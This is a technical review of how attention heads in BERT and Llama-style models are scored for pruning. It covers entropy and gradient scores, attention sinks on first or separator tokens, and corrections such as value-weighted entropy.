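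Both models are fine-tuned versions of the same BERT, so the entropies of their first-layer heads are unlikely to be in opposite orders. More likely, the QNLI scores rewarded diffuse heads. The appendix prints the formula with $\hat E_h$ in place of $1-\hat E_h$, which would have that effect, although the text beside it says that entropy helps to retain focused heads. QNLI is one of the three tasks that gained more than a point at 50%. If this explanation is right, that gain came from protecting diffuse heads.

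The results for Llama-2-7B, a larger model that generates text, are more consistent. Over five seeds on three multiple-choice tasks, adding entropy improved accuracy on every task at every pruning ratio from 10% to 40%, by about 1 to 2 points on average. At 50%, accuracy fell slightly on two of the three tasks. The largest relative gains were on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, where accuracy with 40% of heads removed rose from 29.69% to 34.24%, compared with about 25% for guessing.

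The reliability of the Llama gains is hard to judge from the reported spread between seeds. On two of the tasks, HellaSwag and Winogrande, every standard deviation is exactly one hundredth of the accuracy next to it, which looks like an error. Choi and colleagues found gains of similar size in a separate experiment, where they varied the number of texts used for scoring from 1 to 1,024. They also report that adding entropy to a score based on the norm of the head's output reduced the damage.

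Entropy may add something to the gradient score on this model, though the two are only weakly related. Across heads, their correlation was between −0.17 and +0.29 on the eight BERT tasks, and between −0.13 and −0.17 on five tasks with Llama. Even at 0.29, one score would account for only 8% of the variance in the other. Given the confusion over direction, the signs may not be reliable. These correlations also don't directly show how entropy relates to ablation effects, because the gradient score is itself an estimate.

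### A theoretical argument for keeping focused heads

Choi and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to keep focused heads. They start from the fact that two nearly even attention rows must be close to each other. For rows $p$ and $q$ over $n$ tokens,

$$\Big(\sum_j |p_j-q_j|\Big)^2 \le 4\big[(\ln n - H(p)) + (\ln n - H(q))\big]$$

If two attention rows both have entropies within 0.01 nats of the maximum, the absolute differences between their weights add up to at most 0.28, out of a possible 2. Two focused rows can differ completely, because they may put their weight on different tokens.

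Next they consider replacing one training example. A diffuse head's attention pattern can change only a little as long as the head stays diffuse, but a focused head's pattern could change a great deal. They use this to bound the gap between a pruned model's loss on its training data and on new data. The bound contains a sum of entropy deficits over the pruned heads, so it is lower when those heads are diffuse.

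The sum over removed heads is the weak step. A removed head has no output, so a change in its attention pattern can't affect the pruned model's predictions, but a change in the remaining heads could. If the sum ran over the remaining heads instead, the same reasoning would favour keeping the diffuse heads and removing the focused ones. Even a correct bound of this kind would only limit how large the gap could be, and wouldn't show that removing a particular head makes it larger.

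The argument also conflicts with part of their motivation. They cite earlier research in which persistently low entropy accompanied unstable training, and they suggest that low-entropy heads may make predictions more sensitive to small changes in the input. That would be a reason to remove such heads, but the score they propose protects them. They also cite a review that the model classified correctly before gradient-based pruning but not after. Some of the removed heads had attended strongly to the words that carried the review's sentiment. A single example, chosen because the pruned model failed on it, can only suggest a hypothesis.

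### Entropy against a recomputed gradient score

*Greedy-Gnorm* compares entropy with a different gradient score on the encoders BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa. A head's score is the product of the lengths of the gradients with respect to its query, key and value weights. These are gradients of the length of the model's output vector, so the method needs no labels. It repeatedly removes the head with the lowest score and recalculates every score on the reduced model.

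At equal pruning ratios, this method kept more accuracy than removing heads by entropy or at random. BERT with about 20% of its heads left had an accuracy of 90.08%, down from 96.82%. However, removing all of BERT's 144 heads this way takes 144 rounds of forward and backward passes over the validation data, while ranking them by entropy takes only one set of forward passes.

The two methods differ in when they compute scores as well as in what they measure. Guo and Sheridan argue that scores computed once before pruning become outdated, since every removal changes the rest of the model. A fixed entropy ranking would be at a disadvantage for this reason alone. A fair comparison of gradients and entropy as measures of importance would recompute both after every removal, or neither.

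The gradient score also has an unusual relationship with focus. Let $s_{ik}$ be the score for token $k$ in row $i$ before the softmax. The effect of a small change in it on the head output is

$$\frac{\partial r_i}{\partial s_{ik}} = A_{ik}\,(v_k - r_i)$$

The gradient of a head's output with respect to a token's attention score before the softmax is that token's attention weight times the difference between its value vector and the output. When one token has nearly all the attention, the output nearly equals that token's value vector, so the gradient for its score is close to zero. The gradients for the other tokens' scores are also close to zero because their weights are tiny. The query and key weights affect the output only through these scores, so their gradients almost vanish as well.

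For a row with two tokens and weights $m$ and $1-m$, the effect is proportional to $m(1-m)$. This is 0.25 when the weights are equal and 0.0099 when they are 0.99 and 0.01, about 25 times smaller. The score multiplies the query gradient by the key gradient, so it is more than 600 times smaller in the second case, other things being equal.

*Greedy-Gnorm* should therefore tend to rank the most sharply focused heads near the bottom and remove them early, while the usual entropy rule would keep them until last. If it does, its better results on four encoders are evidence against treating extreme focus as a sign of importance. This evidence is indirect, because recomputing the scores may account for much of the advantage, and a head's score also depends on its value vectors and on how later layers use its output.

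### Flattening a pattern instead of removing a head

Removing a head tests whether the model needs the head's output, which isn't quite the same as needing its focus. A more direct test of focus keeps the head but replaces each row of its attention pattern with equal weights over the tokens it can see, so that the head writes the plain average of their value vectors. The resulting drop in performance shows how much the model depended on the head attending to particular tokens. This drop can be small even when zero ablation of the same head does damage.

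Flattening can be misleading for heads with no-op attention. The no-op head in the earlier example, with value vectors (0, 0) and (2, 1), writes (0.2, 0.1). With equal weights it would write (1, 0.5), which is five times as long. Zeroing the head's output would change little, but flattening its pattern makes it add a large vector that later layers don't normally receive. A flattening test could therefore make such a head look important when the model could do without it. Comparing the result with zero ablation of the same head would reveal this, because flattening would do far more damage.

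## How heads do nothing by attending to a first or delimiter token

The softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to 1 for every query token, even when no token in the text is useful to it. The head can still keep its output small by putting most of the weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero (no-op attention), which leaves little weight for tokens with larger value vectors.

For a head to do nothing this way, the token needs a key that matches nearly every query better than the keys of unrelated words do, and a value vector with a very small norm. In many trained models, the first token and some delimiters have both properties.

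Suppose a head attends over four tokens. The first token's value vector has length 0.1 and the other three have length 5. The head puts 0.97 on the first token and 0.01 on each of the others. Its output can't be longer than the weighted lengths added together:

$$0.97\times 0.1 + 3\times 0.01\times 5 = 0.247$$

Now suppose the head puts 0.97 on one of the other tokens instead, and 0.01 on each of the rest. The output is at least as long as the main contribution minus everything the remaining tokens could cancel:

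$$0.97\times 5 - (0.01\times 0.1 + 2\times 0.01\times 5) = 4.749$$

The output is at least 19 times longer in the second case. But the two rows contain the same four weights, so both have a maximum weight of 0.97 and an entropy of 0.17 nats. Both heads would rank as sharply focused by either score.

More than half of the 0.247 comes from the three tokens with weights of 0.01, because their value vectors are much longer than the first token's. The size of a head's output therefore depends on how much of its attention goes to the first token. With a weight of 0.8 on the first token, the limit on the output rises to 1.08, and with 0.3 it rises to 3.53. A head that gives the first token 0.3 of its attention may be working normally.

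### What BERT's separator token adds

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, measured attention in BERT's 144 heads on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Each passage had up to 128 tokens and contained two paragraphs, each followed by a separator token. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the separators. If the heads had spread their attention evenly, the two separators would have received about 1/64 of it.

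Clark and colleagues suggested that attention to a separator is a "no-op", which a head defaults to when its function doesn't apply, because separators didn't seem to collect summaries of their paragraphs for other heads to read. If they did, heads should attend broadly over the paragraph when the separator is the query token, but more than 90% of the separators' own attention went to themselves and each other.

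They tested this with gradients, by measuring how much the loss on BERT's training task (guessing hidden words) changes with each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, which is where attention to the separators becomes high, the gradients for that attention are very small. The reason this bears on the value vectors is that

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{ij}} = v_j \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r_i}$$

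The second factor is the same for every token in a row, so if a separator's gradient is much smaller than the others in its row, its value vector must be short or point in a direction that hardly affects the loss.

The gradient test changes one attention weight and holds the others fixed, which the softmax doesn't allow. Taking attention away from the separator gives it to other tokens, whose value vectors may be long. Small gradients therefore show that the separator adds little, but moving the head's attention to other tokens could still change the output a great deal.

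Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the value vectors directly. The contribution of token $j$ to the output for token $i$ is its value vector after the output projection, multiplied by the attention weight. They used the length of that vector:

$$\lVert A_{ij}\, W_O v_j \rVert = A_{ij}\,\lVert W_O v_j \rVert$$

If the output projection leaves lengths unchanged in the four-token example, the first token adds a vector of length 0.097 to the head's output, and each of the others adds one of length 0.05. The first token gets 97 times as much attention as any other token, but the vector it adds is only about twice as long.

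On 992 of the Wikipedia passages, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separators, the start token and punctuation received a lot of attention but generally contributed little. The table shows the rank correlation between a token's attention weight and the length of its projected value vector.

| Token type | Correlation between weight and value length |
|---|---|
| Separator | −0.69 |
| Start token | −0.34 |
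| Comma or period | −0.25 |
| All others | −0.06 |

For separators, the heads and rows with the highest weights tend to have the shortest vectors, which largely offsets the high weights. These correlations pool all heads and layers, so part of the −0.69 reflects differences between heads. Those differences matter for ranking heads, since a head that attends more to the separator usually gets less from it per unit of attention. The relationship is much weaker for punctuation, so heavy attention to a comma is a less reliable sign of an idle head.

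Kobayashi and colleagues also found that BERT gives shorter vectors to common words. A word's frequency rank, where 1 is the most common, had a correlation of 0.75 with its average vector length but only 0.06 with its average attention weight. Looking only at attention weights would therefore miss most of how BERT discounts common words.

### Attention sinks in models that generate text

Xiao, Tian and colleagues introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). They wanted models to process endless text without storing the keys and values of every past token. When Llama-2-13B stored them for only the latest 1,024 tokens of a book, its perplexity was 5,158. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so the model could no longer predict the text usefully. When it stored them for the first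 four tokens and the latest 1,020, its perplexity was 5.40.

In Llama-2-7B, heads above the two lowest layers attend heavily to the first token. If that token is no longer available, the softmax redistributes its attention weight over the remaining tokens. In the four-token example, the weight on each of the other three tokens would rise from 0.01 to 0.33, and the output could grow from at most 0.25 to as much as 5. The head would then disrupt the later layers, as it would with a flattened pattern.

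Xiao and colleagues then replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, and the perplexity was 5.60. Having some token in those positions mattered more than which token it was. Dropping the first tokens raised perplexity from 9.59 to 3,360 in Llama-2-7B, but only from 12.12 to 17.90 in Falcon-7B.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, measured how common attention sinks are. They counted a head as having a sink if its attention weight on the first token was above 0.3 on texts of 64 tokens. The table shows the percentage of heads with a sink.

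| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.00 | 70.29 | 62.28 |
| Mistral-7B | 97.49 | 75.21 | 0.00 |
| Llama-2-7B | 92.47 | 90.13 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.02 | 91.23 | 0.00 |

A head that puts 0.3 of its attention on the first token can still write a vector with a large norm, so these percentages don't mean that nearly every head in Llama-3-8B is idle. The sink also appears in the random-token column, so it doesn't depend on the meaning of the text.

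The way the sink forms explains the results for repeated tokens. In Llama-3-8B, from about the second layer, the first token's vector in the residual stream is far longer than the others because a few of its entries are very large. Before each attention layer, a normalisation step rescales the vector, which keeps those few entries large and shrinks the rest. The resulting key and value vectors are both shorter than average, but the key still attracts attention because it points in nearly the same direction as most queries.

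Gu and colleagues prove that when a text is one token repeated, models like Llama compute the same vector at every position. Every position then has the huge entries, so no single token stands out. GPT-2 adds a separate learned vector at each position, so its first token can still be distinguished from the rest.

First-token weight also depends on the length of the text. In the four-token example, the exponentiated score of the first token is 97 times that of each other token. If that ratio stayed the same, the first token's weight would fall to 0.49 with 99 other tokens and to 0.09 with 999. Gu and colleagues observed that the share of heads with a sink tends to fall as texts get longer, and they recommend comparing models at a fixed length.

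Sinks have a large effect on maximum attention weight. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter threshold of 0.8 to the Llama 3.1 models. They found that 46% of heads exceeded it in the 8B model, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model, which has 16,128 heads. The largest weight in a row is at least as large as the weight on the first token, so at least 78% of the heads in the 405B model have a maximum attention weight above 0.8. In Voita and colleagues' translation models, by contrast, a score that high was typical of the heads that point to a neighbouring word.

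Barbero and colleagues also write that almost 80% of the attention in the 405B model goes to the BOS token, but the measurement they cite is the share of heads that attend strongly to the first token. In 78% of heads, that token receives more than 0.8 of the attention, which implies only that it receives at least 63% of the attention on average.

### Heads that are idle on some texts and active on others

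A head can be active on one token and do nothing on the next. One head in BERT's eighth layer links direct objects to their verbs. Clark and colleagues found that it picked the right verb for 86.8% of objects, compared with 40.0% for always choosing the word at the best fixed distance. In the same head, words that aren't nouns mostly attend to the separator token.

Barbero and colleagues describe a similar head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it sharply, and otherwise it attends to the BOS token. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the BOS token the shortest. The head's maximum attention weight is about equally high whether it is active on an apostrophe or idle on the BOS token.

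Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, built a small task to study this switching. Each sequence of characters starts with a BOS token. After most characters, the next one is drawn from fixed probabilities that depend only on the current one. After any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the next character is a copy of the one before the trigger.

They trained a one-layer, one-head transformer on this task. On trigger characters, the head attended to the preceding character, and on all others it attended to the BOS token, which had the shortest value vector. When they set the head's output to zero, the model did worse than random guessing on the copying part but as well as before on the rest, which the MLP handles.

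They then found a head in Llama-2-7B that behaves the same way on real text. Head 25 in layer 16 (counting from 0) attends to the first token on Wikipedia articles but to other tokens on code from GitHub. Setting its output to zero clearly raised the loss on code but hardly changed it on Wikipedia.

This head's ablation effect therefore depends on the test data. If code makes up 5% of the test tokens and the head matters only there, its average effect is a twentieth of its effect on code. Someone who pruned heads by their average effect on mostly prose could remove it and damage the model's programming ability. A head with a sink on one kind of text is probably idle on that text, but it may be active on others.

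Gu and colleagues found that the share of heads with a sink barely changed across 17 categories of text, including code. This is compatible with the Llama-2 example, because some heads may become active as others become idle, which would leave the total unchanged. Gu and colleagues' threshold of 0.3 is also low enough for a head to pass it while it is active on many rows.

### Why training produces sinks

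Xiao and colleagues explain attention sinks as tokens that receive leftover attention. The first token is the natural choice because every later token can attend to it.

Where the sink forms depends on the training data as well as on visibility. Gu and colleagues trained small models with about 60 million parameters and changed the first few tokens of the training texts. When they placed the same token in the second or third position of every text, the sink moved to that token. When they replaced the first two tokens with random ones, 14% of heads had a sink on the second token and 2% on the first. Sinks appeared only after enough training on enough data. In their standard setup, this happened between 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

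Guo and colleagues propose that attention sinks and short value vectors reinforce each other during training. If the first token's value vector is already short, a head whose output would otherwise do harm can reduce the loss by attending more to that token. Once the token gets most of the attention, any useless content in its value vector affects almost every output, so training shortens the vector further. In a simplified version of their task, they prove that the first token's score before the softmax grows like half the logarithm of training time when its value vector is small and constant.

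They saw a similar pattern in OLMo-7B, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. In layer 24, the first token and the period soon received over 90% of the attention. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, their value vectors became much smaller than those of other tokens.

Barbero and colleagues suggest that sinks help keep tokens' vectors distinct. Each attention layer mixes information between tokens, and with enough layers or enough text the vectors can become too similar to tell apart. A head that attends to an empty token mixes nothing. Barbero and colleagues derive a limit on how much a change to one token can affect another token's final vector. The limit sums the products of attention weights along every path between the two tokens through the layers. A path through two weights of 0.01 adds only 0.0001, so when heads attend heavily to the first token, most paths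 between the other tokens add very little.

If this account is right, models trained on longer texts should have more sinks, and Barbero and colleagues found this in models with about 120 million parameters. Models trained on texts of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many. All reached similar losses. The results of Gu and colleagues also support this account, because restricting each token's attention to a short window of recent tokens prevented sinks.

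The account also predicts more sinks in larger models. The Llama 3.1 results fit this, but Gu and colleagues found a clear increase with size in only one of the five model families they compared, Pythia. Their lower threshold may explain part of the disagreement. If 99% of the heads in Llama-3-8B already pass it, the percentage can't rise much in a larger model.

The most direct test of the mixing account is harder to interpret. Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread to the vectors of other tokens. It spread much further without the BOS token. But a model that always had a BOS token in training may fail without one for other reasons. In their own small models trained with a BOS token in front of every text, leaving it out raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The wider spread in Gemma could be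 part of a similar general breakdown.

The accounts disagree most over whether sinks are useful. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks must do something important, because training produces them so consistently without anyone designing them. Guo and colleagues' result on a small task is a partial counterexample. Their model solved the task almost perfectly after about 1,000 steps, but its attention to the BOS token kept growing and that token's value vector kept shrinking long afterwards.

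Their proof also shows that the simplified model can reach the lowest possible loss without a strong sink. The BOS token's value vector can cancel what the head picks up from the other tokens, except for an equal amount added to the score of every possible next character, which doesn't change the predictions. However, the proof assumes that each character occurs equally often in every context. In real text the mix of tokens varies, so a fixed vector can't cancel what the head picks up from them. Attending almost entirely to an empty token works for any mix, which may be why training leads to it.

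### Rows that can sum to less than 1

If the softmax causes sinks, they should disappear when a head's attention weights over the tokens can sum to less than one. Gu and colleagues tested this in their small models by adding an extra slot that every token can attend to, or by replacing the softmax. The table shows the percentage of heads with a sink on the extra slot and on the first token.

| Change to attention | Sink on extra slot | Sink on first token | Loss on held-out text |
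|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.18 | 3.73 |
| Slot with learned key and value | 72.76 | 0.04 | 3.72 |
| Slot with learned key, value of zero | 73.34 | 0.00 | 3.72 |
| Learned value only, no key | – | 17.53 | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid, rows rescaled to sum to 1 | – | 30.24 | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid, no rescaling | – | 0.44 | 3.70 |

A slot with a value of zero adds nothing to the head's output, so attending to it is the same as letting the weights on the real tokens sum to less than 1. Adding this slot removed the first-token sink completely without raising the loss. This is strong evidence that heads in these models use the first token as a place to put attention and don't need its value vector.

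The sigmoid turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores, so a head can give every token a weight near zero. Using it also removed the sinks, and rescaling the rows to sum to 1 brought them back. In models with a billion parameters, sigmoid attention without rescaling reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45% to 2%, but the loss was slightly higher (3.10 compared with 3.07). These results are evidence against sinks being necessary, but they are consistent with the mixing account, because a sigmoid head can avoid mixing without a sink. Guo and colleagues got a similar result in their small task by replacing the softmax with a ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero.

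An older proposal adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{1+\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the score before the softmax. This has the same effect as a slot whose key and value are both zero. Xiao and colleagues trained a model with 160 million parameters this way, and it still relied on its first tokens. Its perplexity was 29,214 when it could see only the latest 1,024 tokens, 19.90 when it could also see the first token, and 18.01 with the first four.

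The fixed key may explain the difference. The slot's score is always zero, so the head can use it only by making the scores of all the real tokens strongly negative. With 1,000 tokens, each score would have to be about −10 for the real tokens to receive a total of 0.03 of the attention. When the slot has a learned key, as in the models of Gu and colleagues, the head only has to raise the slot's score.

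Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, give a theoretical reason to let heads switch off. In their model, one token in each sequence contains a signal, the others are pure noise, and the prediction is the average of the heads' outputs. They prove that ordinary softmax is generally not the best choice, because a redundant head always adds noise. Giving each head a fixed output weight helps only partly, since the same weight applies to every input. Their model has no token with an empty value vector for a redundant head to attend to, so the result shows the noise that idle heads would add if they could not form sinks.

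Another approach is to multiply the head's output by a gate, a number that depends on the current input. Sagitova and colleagues cite earlier research in which gating each head's output improved performance.

Both approaches change what the proxy scores measure. With a gate, a head can give 0.97 of its attention to a content token and still write almost nothing. For example, a gate of 0.02 reduces an output norm of 4.8 to about 0.1. The attention pattern looks focused and has no sink, so even someone who checked for sinks would overestimate the head's importance.

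With sigmoid attention, the weights in a row don't sum to 1, so entropy has no standard meaning until the row is rescaled. Rescaling hides how small the weights were, which is the evidence that the head is idle. For example, weights of 0.001 on one token and 0.00001 on each of three others become 0.97 and 0.01, the same row as in the four-token example. Maximum attention weight works better if it is computed from the original weights, because an idle head then scores close to 0.

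### When a sink is not empty

Under a causal mask, a BOS token at the start has the same value vector in a given head for every text, so that vector can't contain information about the text that follows. The head can still vary how much of the vector it adds. If the vector has a large norm, a weight of 0.9 for some query tokens and 0.1 for others gives later layers a signal that distinguishes the two groups.

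Delimiters later in the text are different, because they can attend to what came before them, and in an encoder they can attend to everything. Clark and colleagues found that BERT's start token attends broadly in the last layer, with an average entropy of 3.89 nats, equivalent to attending evenly to about 49 tokens. BERT uses that token's final vector to predict whether the second paragraph follows the first, which shows that a special token can hold a summary of the text. It doesn't show that heads get information from a sink, because no later head attends to that vector. The separators in the middle layers, by contrast, attend almost only to one another.

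Replacing the first tokens with line breaks raised perplexity from 5.40 to 5.60, an increase in loss of 0.04 nats per token. This gives a rough idea of how much the content of the first tokens matters. Some of the increase may come from losing the information in the original tokens, and some from line breaks working slightly less well as sinks.

A head can still use a token as a sink when the token's value vector is small but not zero. Gu and colleagues gave the extra slot a fixed value vector of a chosen length. At a length of 1, about 70% of heads had a sink there, almost as many as at zero. At a length of 5, the share was 44% or 28%, depending on the vector's direction, and at 20 it was 2% or less. The loss stayed between 3.71 and 3.73 throughout.

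Heads with a sink on such a slot add nearly the same non-zero vector at every position, and the rest of the model adapts to that vector during training. Zero ablation and mean ablation can therefore give very different results for these heads, as they can for any head whose output is nearly constant.

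## Adjusting pattern scores for attention that carries nothing

Researchers who prune heads usually treat low attention entropy as a sign that a head is important, while those who study inactive heads treat it as a sign that a head is idle. Choi and colleagues raise the scores of low-entropy heads so that pruning spares them. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues flag a head as potentially inactive when its average entropy falls below a threshold. They don't flag heads with very diffuse attention, because such attention is common in early layers, which tend to matter.

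Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, kept the heads that an entropy threshold for inactivity would remove. They studied models that combine attention layers with state-space layers, which carry a running summary of the text. In each attention layer, they kept the few heads with the lowest entropy and set the outputs of the others to zero. The table shows how this changed the scores of one model, Jamba-Mini-1.6, on two sets of benchmark questions.

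| Heads kept per attention layer | GLUE (language tasks) | MMLU (exam questions) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 32, lowest entropy | −9.1 points | about −6 points |
| None | −6.6 points | about −42 points |

The MMLU result shows that the five most focused heads preserve something useful, but on GLUE, keeping them was worse than removing all attention. Michalak and Abreu take this as a hint that their way of choosing heads is suboptimal. Some of the chosen heads may have been idle heads with an attention sink, but they didn't check. They also didn't compare the five heads with five random ones on these benchmarks, so it isn't clear how much of the MMLU result depends on low entropy.

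Gupta and colleagues found two heads in the first layer of their model for tabular data with nearly the same normalised entropy, 0.22 for one and 0.22 to 0.24 for the other. Removing the first had almost no effect, while removing the second had the largest effect in the experiment.

Entropy doesn't depend on which token gets the attention. Choi and colleagues noticed that some heads that survived gradient-based pruning attended strongly to uninformative tokens, and they argue that these heads contribute little. But their entropy term would protect these heads as much as heads that attend to the decisive words. Correcting for this requires information about the tokens, their value vectors or both.

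### Leaving out the sink token

The simplest correction is to ignore the sink token when scoring each row. Voita and colleagues excluded the end-of-sentence token from their version of maximum attention weight, although the only reason they gave was that it "is not a real token".

Entropy is harder to correct, because the remaining weights no longer sum to 1. Suppose a row gives the sink a weight of $s_i$. Dividing the other weights by $1-s_i$ makes them sum to 1 again, and the entropy of the rescaled row, $\tilde H_i$, is related to the original entropy by

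$$H_i = -s_i\ln s_i-(1-s_i)\ln(1-s_i) + (1-s_i)\,\tilde H_i$$

When $s_i$ is close to 1, the rescaled entropy hardly affects the original entropy, so a score based on the rescaled entropy depends entirely on a negligible part of the row's attention.

The table shows this for three heads, using the value vectors from the earlier four-token example (length 0.1 for the sink and 5 for the other tokens). The last column gives the value-weighted entropy, explained later in this section.

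| Attention weights (sink first) | Output norm | Entropy | Maximum without sink | Entropy without sink, rescaled | Value-weighted entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | at most 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 1.10 | 1.34 |
| 0.97, 0.028, 0.001, 0.001 | at most 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | at least 4.75 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The first two heads are both idle. After rescaling, the first looks as diffuse as a row of three tokens can be, and the second looks focused. This difference comes entirely from how the remaining 0.03 of attention is distributed. Omitting the rescaling doesn't help, because the first head's entropy terms for the remaining tokens then add up to only 0.14, which would make the head look focused again.

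The maximum weight, computed without the sink, separates the idle heads from the active one in this example. However, an active head that spreads its attention evenly over 50 words also has a maximum of 0.02, so a low score can mean that a head is either idle or diffuse.

One remedy for entropy is to average the rescaled values over rows with weights of $1-s_i$, so that rows where the head is idle contribute little. Suppose a head is idle on 90% of rows, with a sink weight of 0.97 and a rescaled entropy of 1.10, and active on the other 10%, with a sink weight of 0.1 and a rescaled entropy of 0.2. The plain average is 1.01 and the weighted average is 0.41, which is closer to the entropy on active rows. A head that is idle on every row would still get an arbitrary score, so the average sink weight needs to be reported as well.

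Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measured an average attention entropy of 1.21 with the first token and 2.61 without it in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Some of that rise comes from heads that are active on other tokens and some from the leftover weights of idle heads, but the average doesn't show how much comes from each.

Under a causal mask, leaving out the first token also empties the first row and leaves only one token in the second. After rescaling, the second row has an entropy of 0 and a maximum weight of 1 whatever the head does, so both rows should be dropped.

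All these corrections depend on knowing which tokens are sinks. In their tests of token importance, Cunningham and Muça Cirone count a token as a sink if its vector has a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the BOS token's vector, meaning the two point in almost the same direction. This method finds sinks later in the text, but only in models where the BOS token is itself a sink.

### First-token weight

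Instead of removing the sink from the score, researchers can measure the sink directly. The first-token weight of a head on a text of $n$ tokens is the average of the first column of its attention pattern, and the head counts as having a sink if

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}A_{i1} > \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. Gu and colleagues define the same average for any token $k$, taken over the rows from $k$ onwards. They write that there is no principled way to find the best threshold. They chose 0.3 because it is fairly strict but less sensitive to text length than higher values.

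First-token weight could help interpret low entropy. A low-entropy head is probably idle on a given text if its first-token weight is high, and probably focused on something else if that weight is low. The two scores mostly flag different heads. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set each threshold to flag about 10% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than 19% of the heads flagged for low entropy were also flagged for high first-token weight, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

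One reason may be that a head with a sink still spreads a little attention over the rest of the text. A head that puts 0.95 of its attention on the first token and spreads the rest evenly over 999 others has an entropy of 0.54 nats, compared with 0.33 nats for a head that splits its attention 0.9 to 0.1 between two tokens.

The first token isn't always the sink. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared attention patterns in the last eight layers of several models on the same exam question. The sink was the first token in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, but tended to be the second in Qwen2.5-7B. Llama-2-7B and OLMo-2-7B each had two sinks, and the position of the second differed between the two models.

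A head that puts all its attention on the second token has a first-token weight of only $1/n$, because the first row always has a weight of 1 on the first token. This is the lowest possible score, so the rule rates a head with an extreme sink as the least likely to have one. A head that divides its attention equally between two sinks scores at most about 0.5 on a long text, so a strict threshold would miss it.

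Checking every column of the attention pattern for a high average would find sinks in other positions. But many tokens may attend to the same word, such as the subject of a short text, because it matters, so a high average doesn't show that the attention carries nothing. The averages for columns near the end also cover very few rows, and the last column has only one usable weight.

The score also depends on the test data, even within one model. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues looked for the thresholds that would flag 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on three benchmarks.

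| Benchmark | Solved examples in the prompt | Threshold that flags 15% of heads |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 5 | 0.077 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 5 | 0.109 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 0 | 0.265 |

The MMLU threshold would therefore flag more than 15% of heads on PIQA, and the PIQA threshold would flag fewer than 15% on MMLU. Gu and colleagues' threshold of 0.3 would flag fewer than 15% on all three.

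The layers in which the rule flags the most heads also depend on the benchmark. On MMLU, it flagged more than 60% of the heads in layer 23, a late layer, and on PIQA it flagged more than 50% of those in layer 3, an early one. Removing the flagged heads would therefore cut different parts of the model depending on the benchmark used to choose them.

Prompt length probably explains part of this, because first-token weight tends to fall as texts get longer. A prompt with five solved MMLU questions has about 3,000 tokens, while PIQA prompts contain only the question. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues gave OLMo-2-7B-Instruct longer and longer portions of three educational texts, the share of heads that the rule flagged kept falling. They also found that a small share of heads in Qwen2.5-7B had a first-token weight above 0.8 on educational web pages of varied length, but almost none did on MMLU.

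Even a head with no preference for the first token scores higher on short texts. If it spreads its attention evenly over all visible tokens, its first-token weight averages 0.13 on a 30-token text and 0.003 on a 3,000-token text. This may partly explain why the rule flags so many early heads on PIQA, since heads in early layers tend to spread their attention widely. Evenly spread attention isn't enough on its own, because 0.13 is well below the PIQA threshold of 0.265.

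Comparing texts of the same length would remove the simplest source of error, but the texts could still differ in content and in the position of the attention sink. First-token weight also ignores the value vectors and misses many of the heads that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could remove with little loss of accuracy.

### Weighting attention by value vectors

Value vectors provide a way to discount empty tokens without first deciding which tokens they are. The method takes the weighted value-vector lengths that Kobayashi and colleagues measured in BERT and rescales each row to sum to 1:

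$$w_{ij}=\frac{A_{ij}\lVert W_O v_j\rVert}{\sum_l A_{il}\lVert W_O v_l\rVert}$$

We can then compute entropy and maximum weight from $w_{ij}$ instead of $A_{ij}$. In the table of three heads, which assumes that the output projection preserves lengths, the active head has a value-weighted entropy of 0.11. The two idle heads have value-weighted entropies of 1.34 and 0.85, although their ordinary entropy was as low as the active head's. This correction works for a sink at any position, but it leaves the scores unchanged if all value vectors have the same length.

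Value-weighted entropy still can't show that a head is idle, because rescaling the row removes information about size. If every value vector in a head became 100 times shorter, the head's output would shrink by the same factor, but its value-weighted entropy would not change. If the sink's value vector were exactly zero, the result would be the same as leaving out the sink and rescaling, so the two idle heads would score 1.10 and 0.29, and the second would again look focused.

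In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the value-weighted entropy without the first token was 2.58, almost the same as the 2.61 for ordinary attention. This suggests that, on average, differences in value length among the other tokens have little effect on entropy, and that the weighting helps mainly by discounting the sink. The entropy of individual heads could still change a lot, since increases in some can offset decreases in others.

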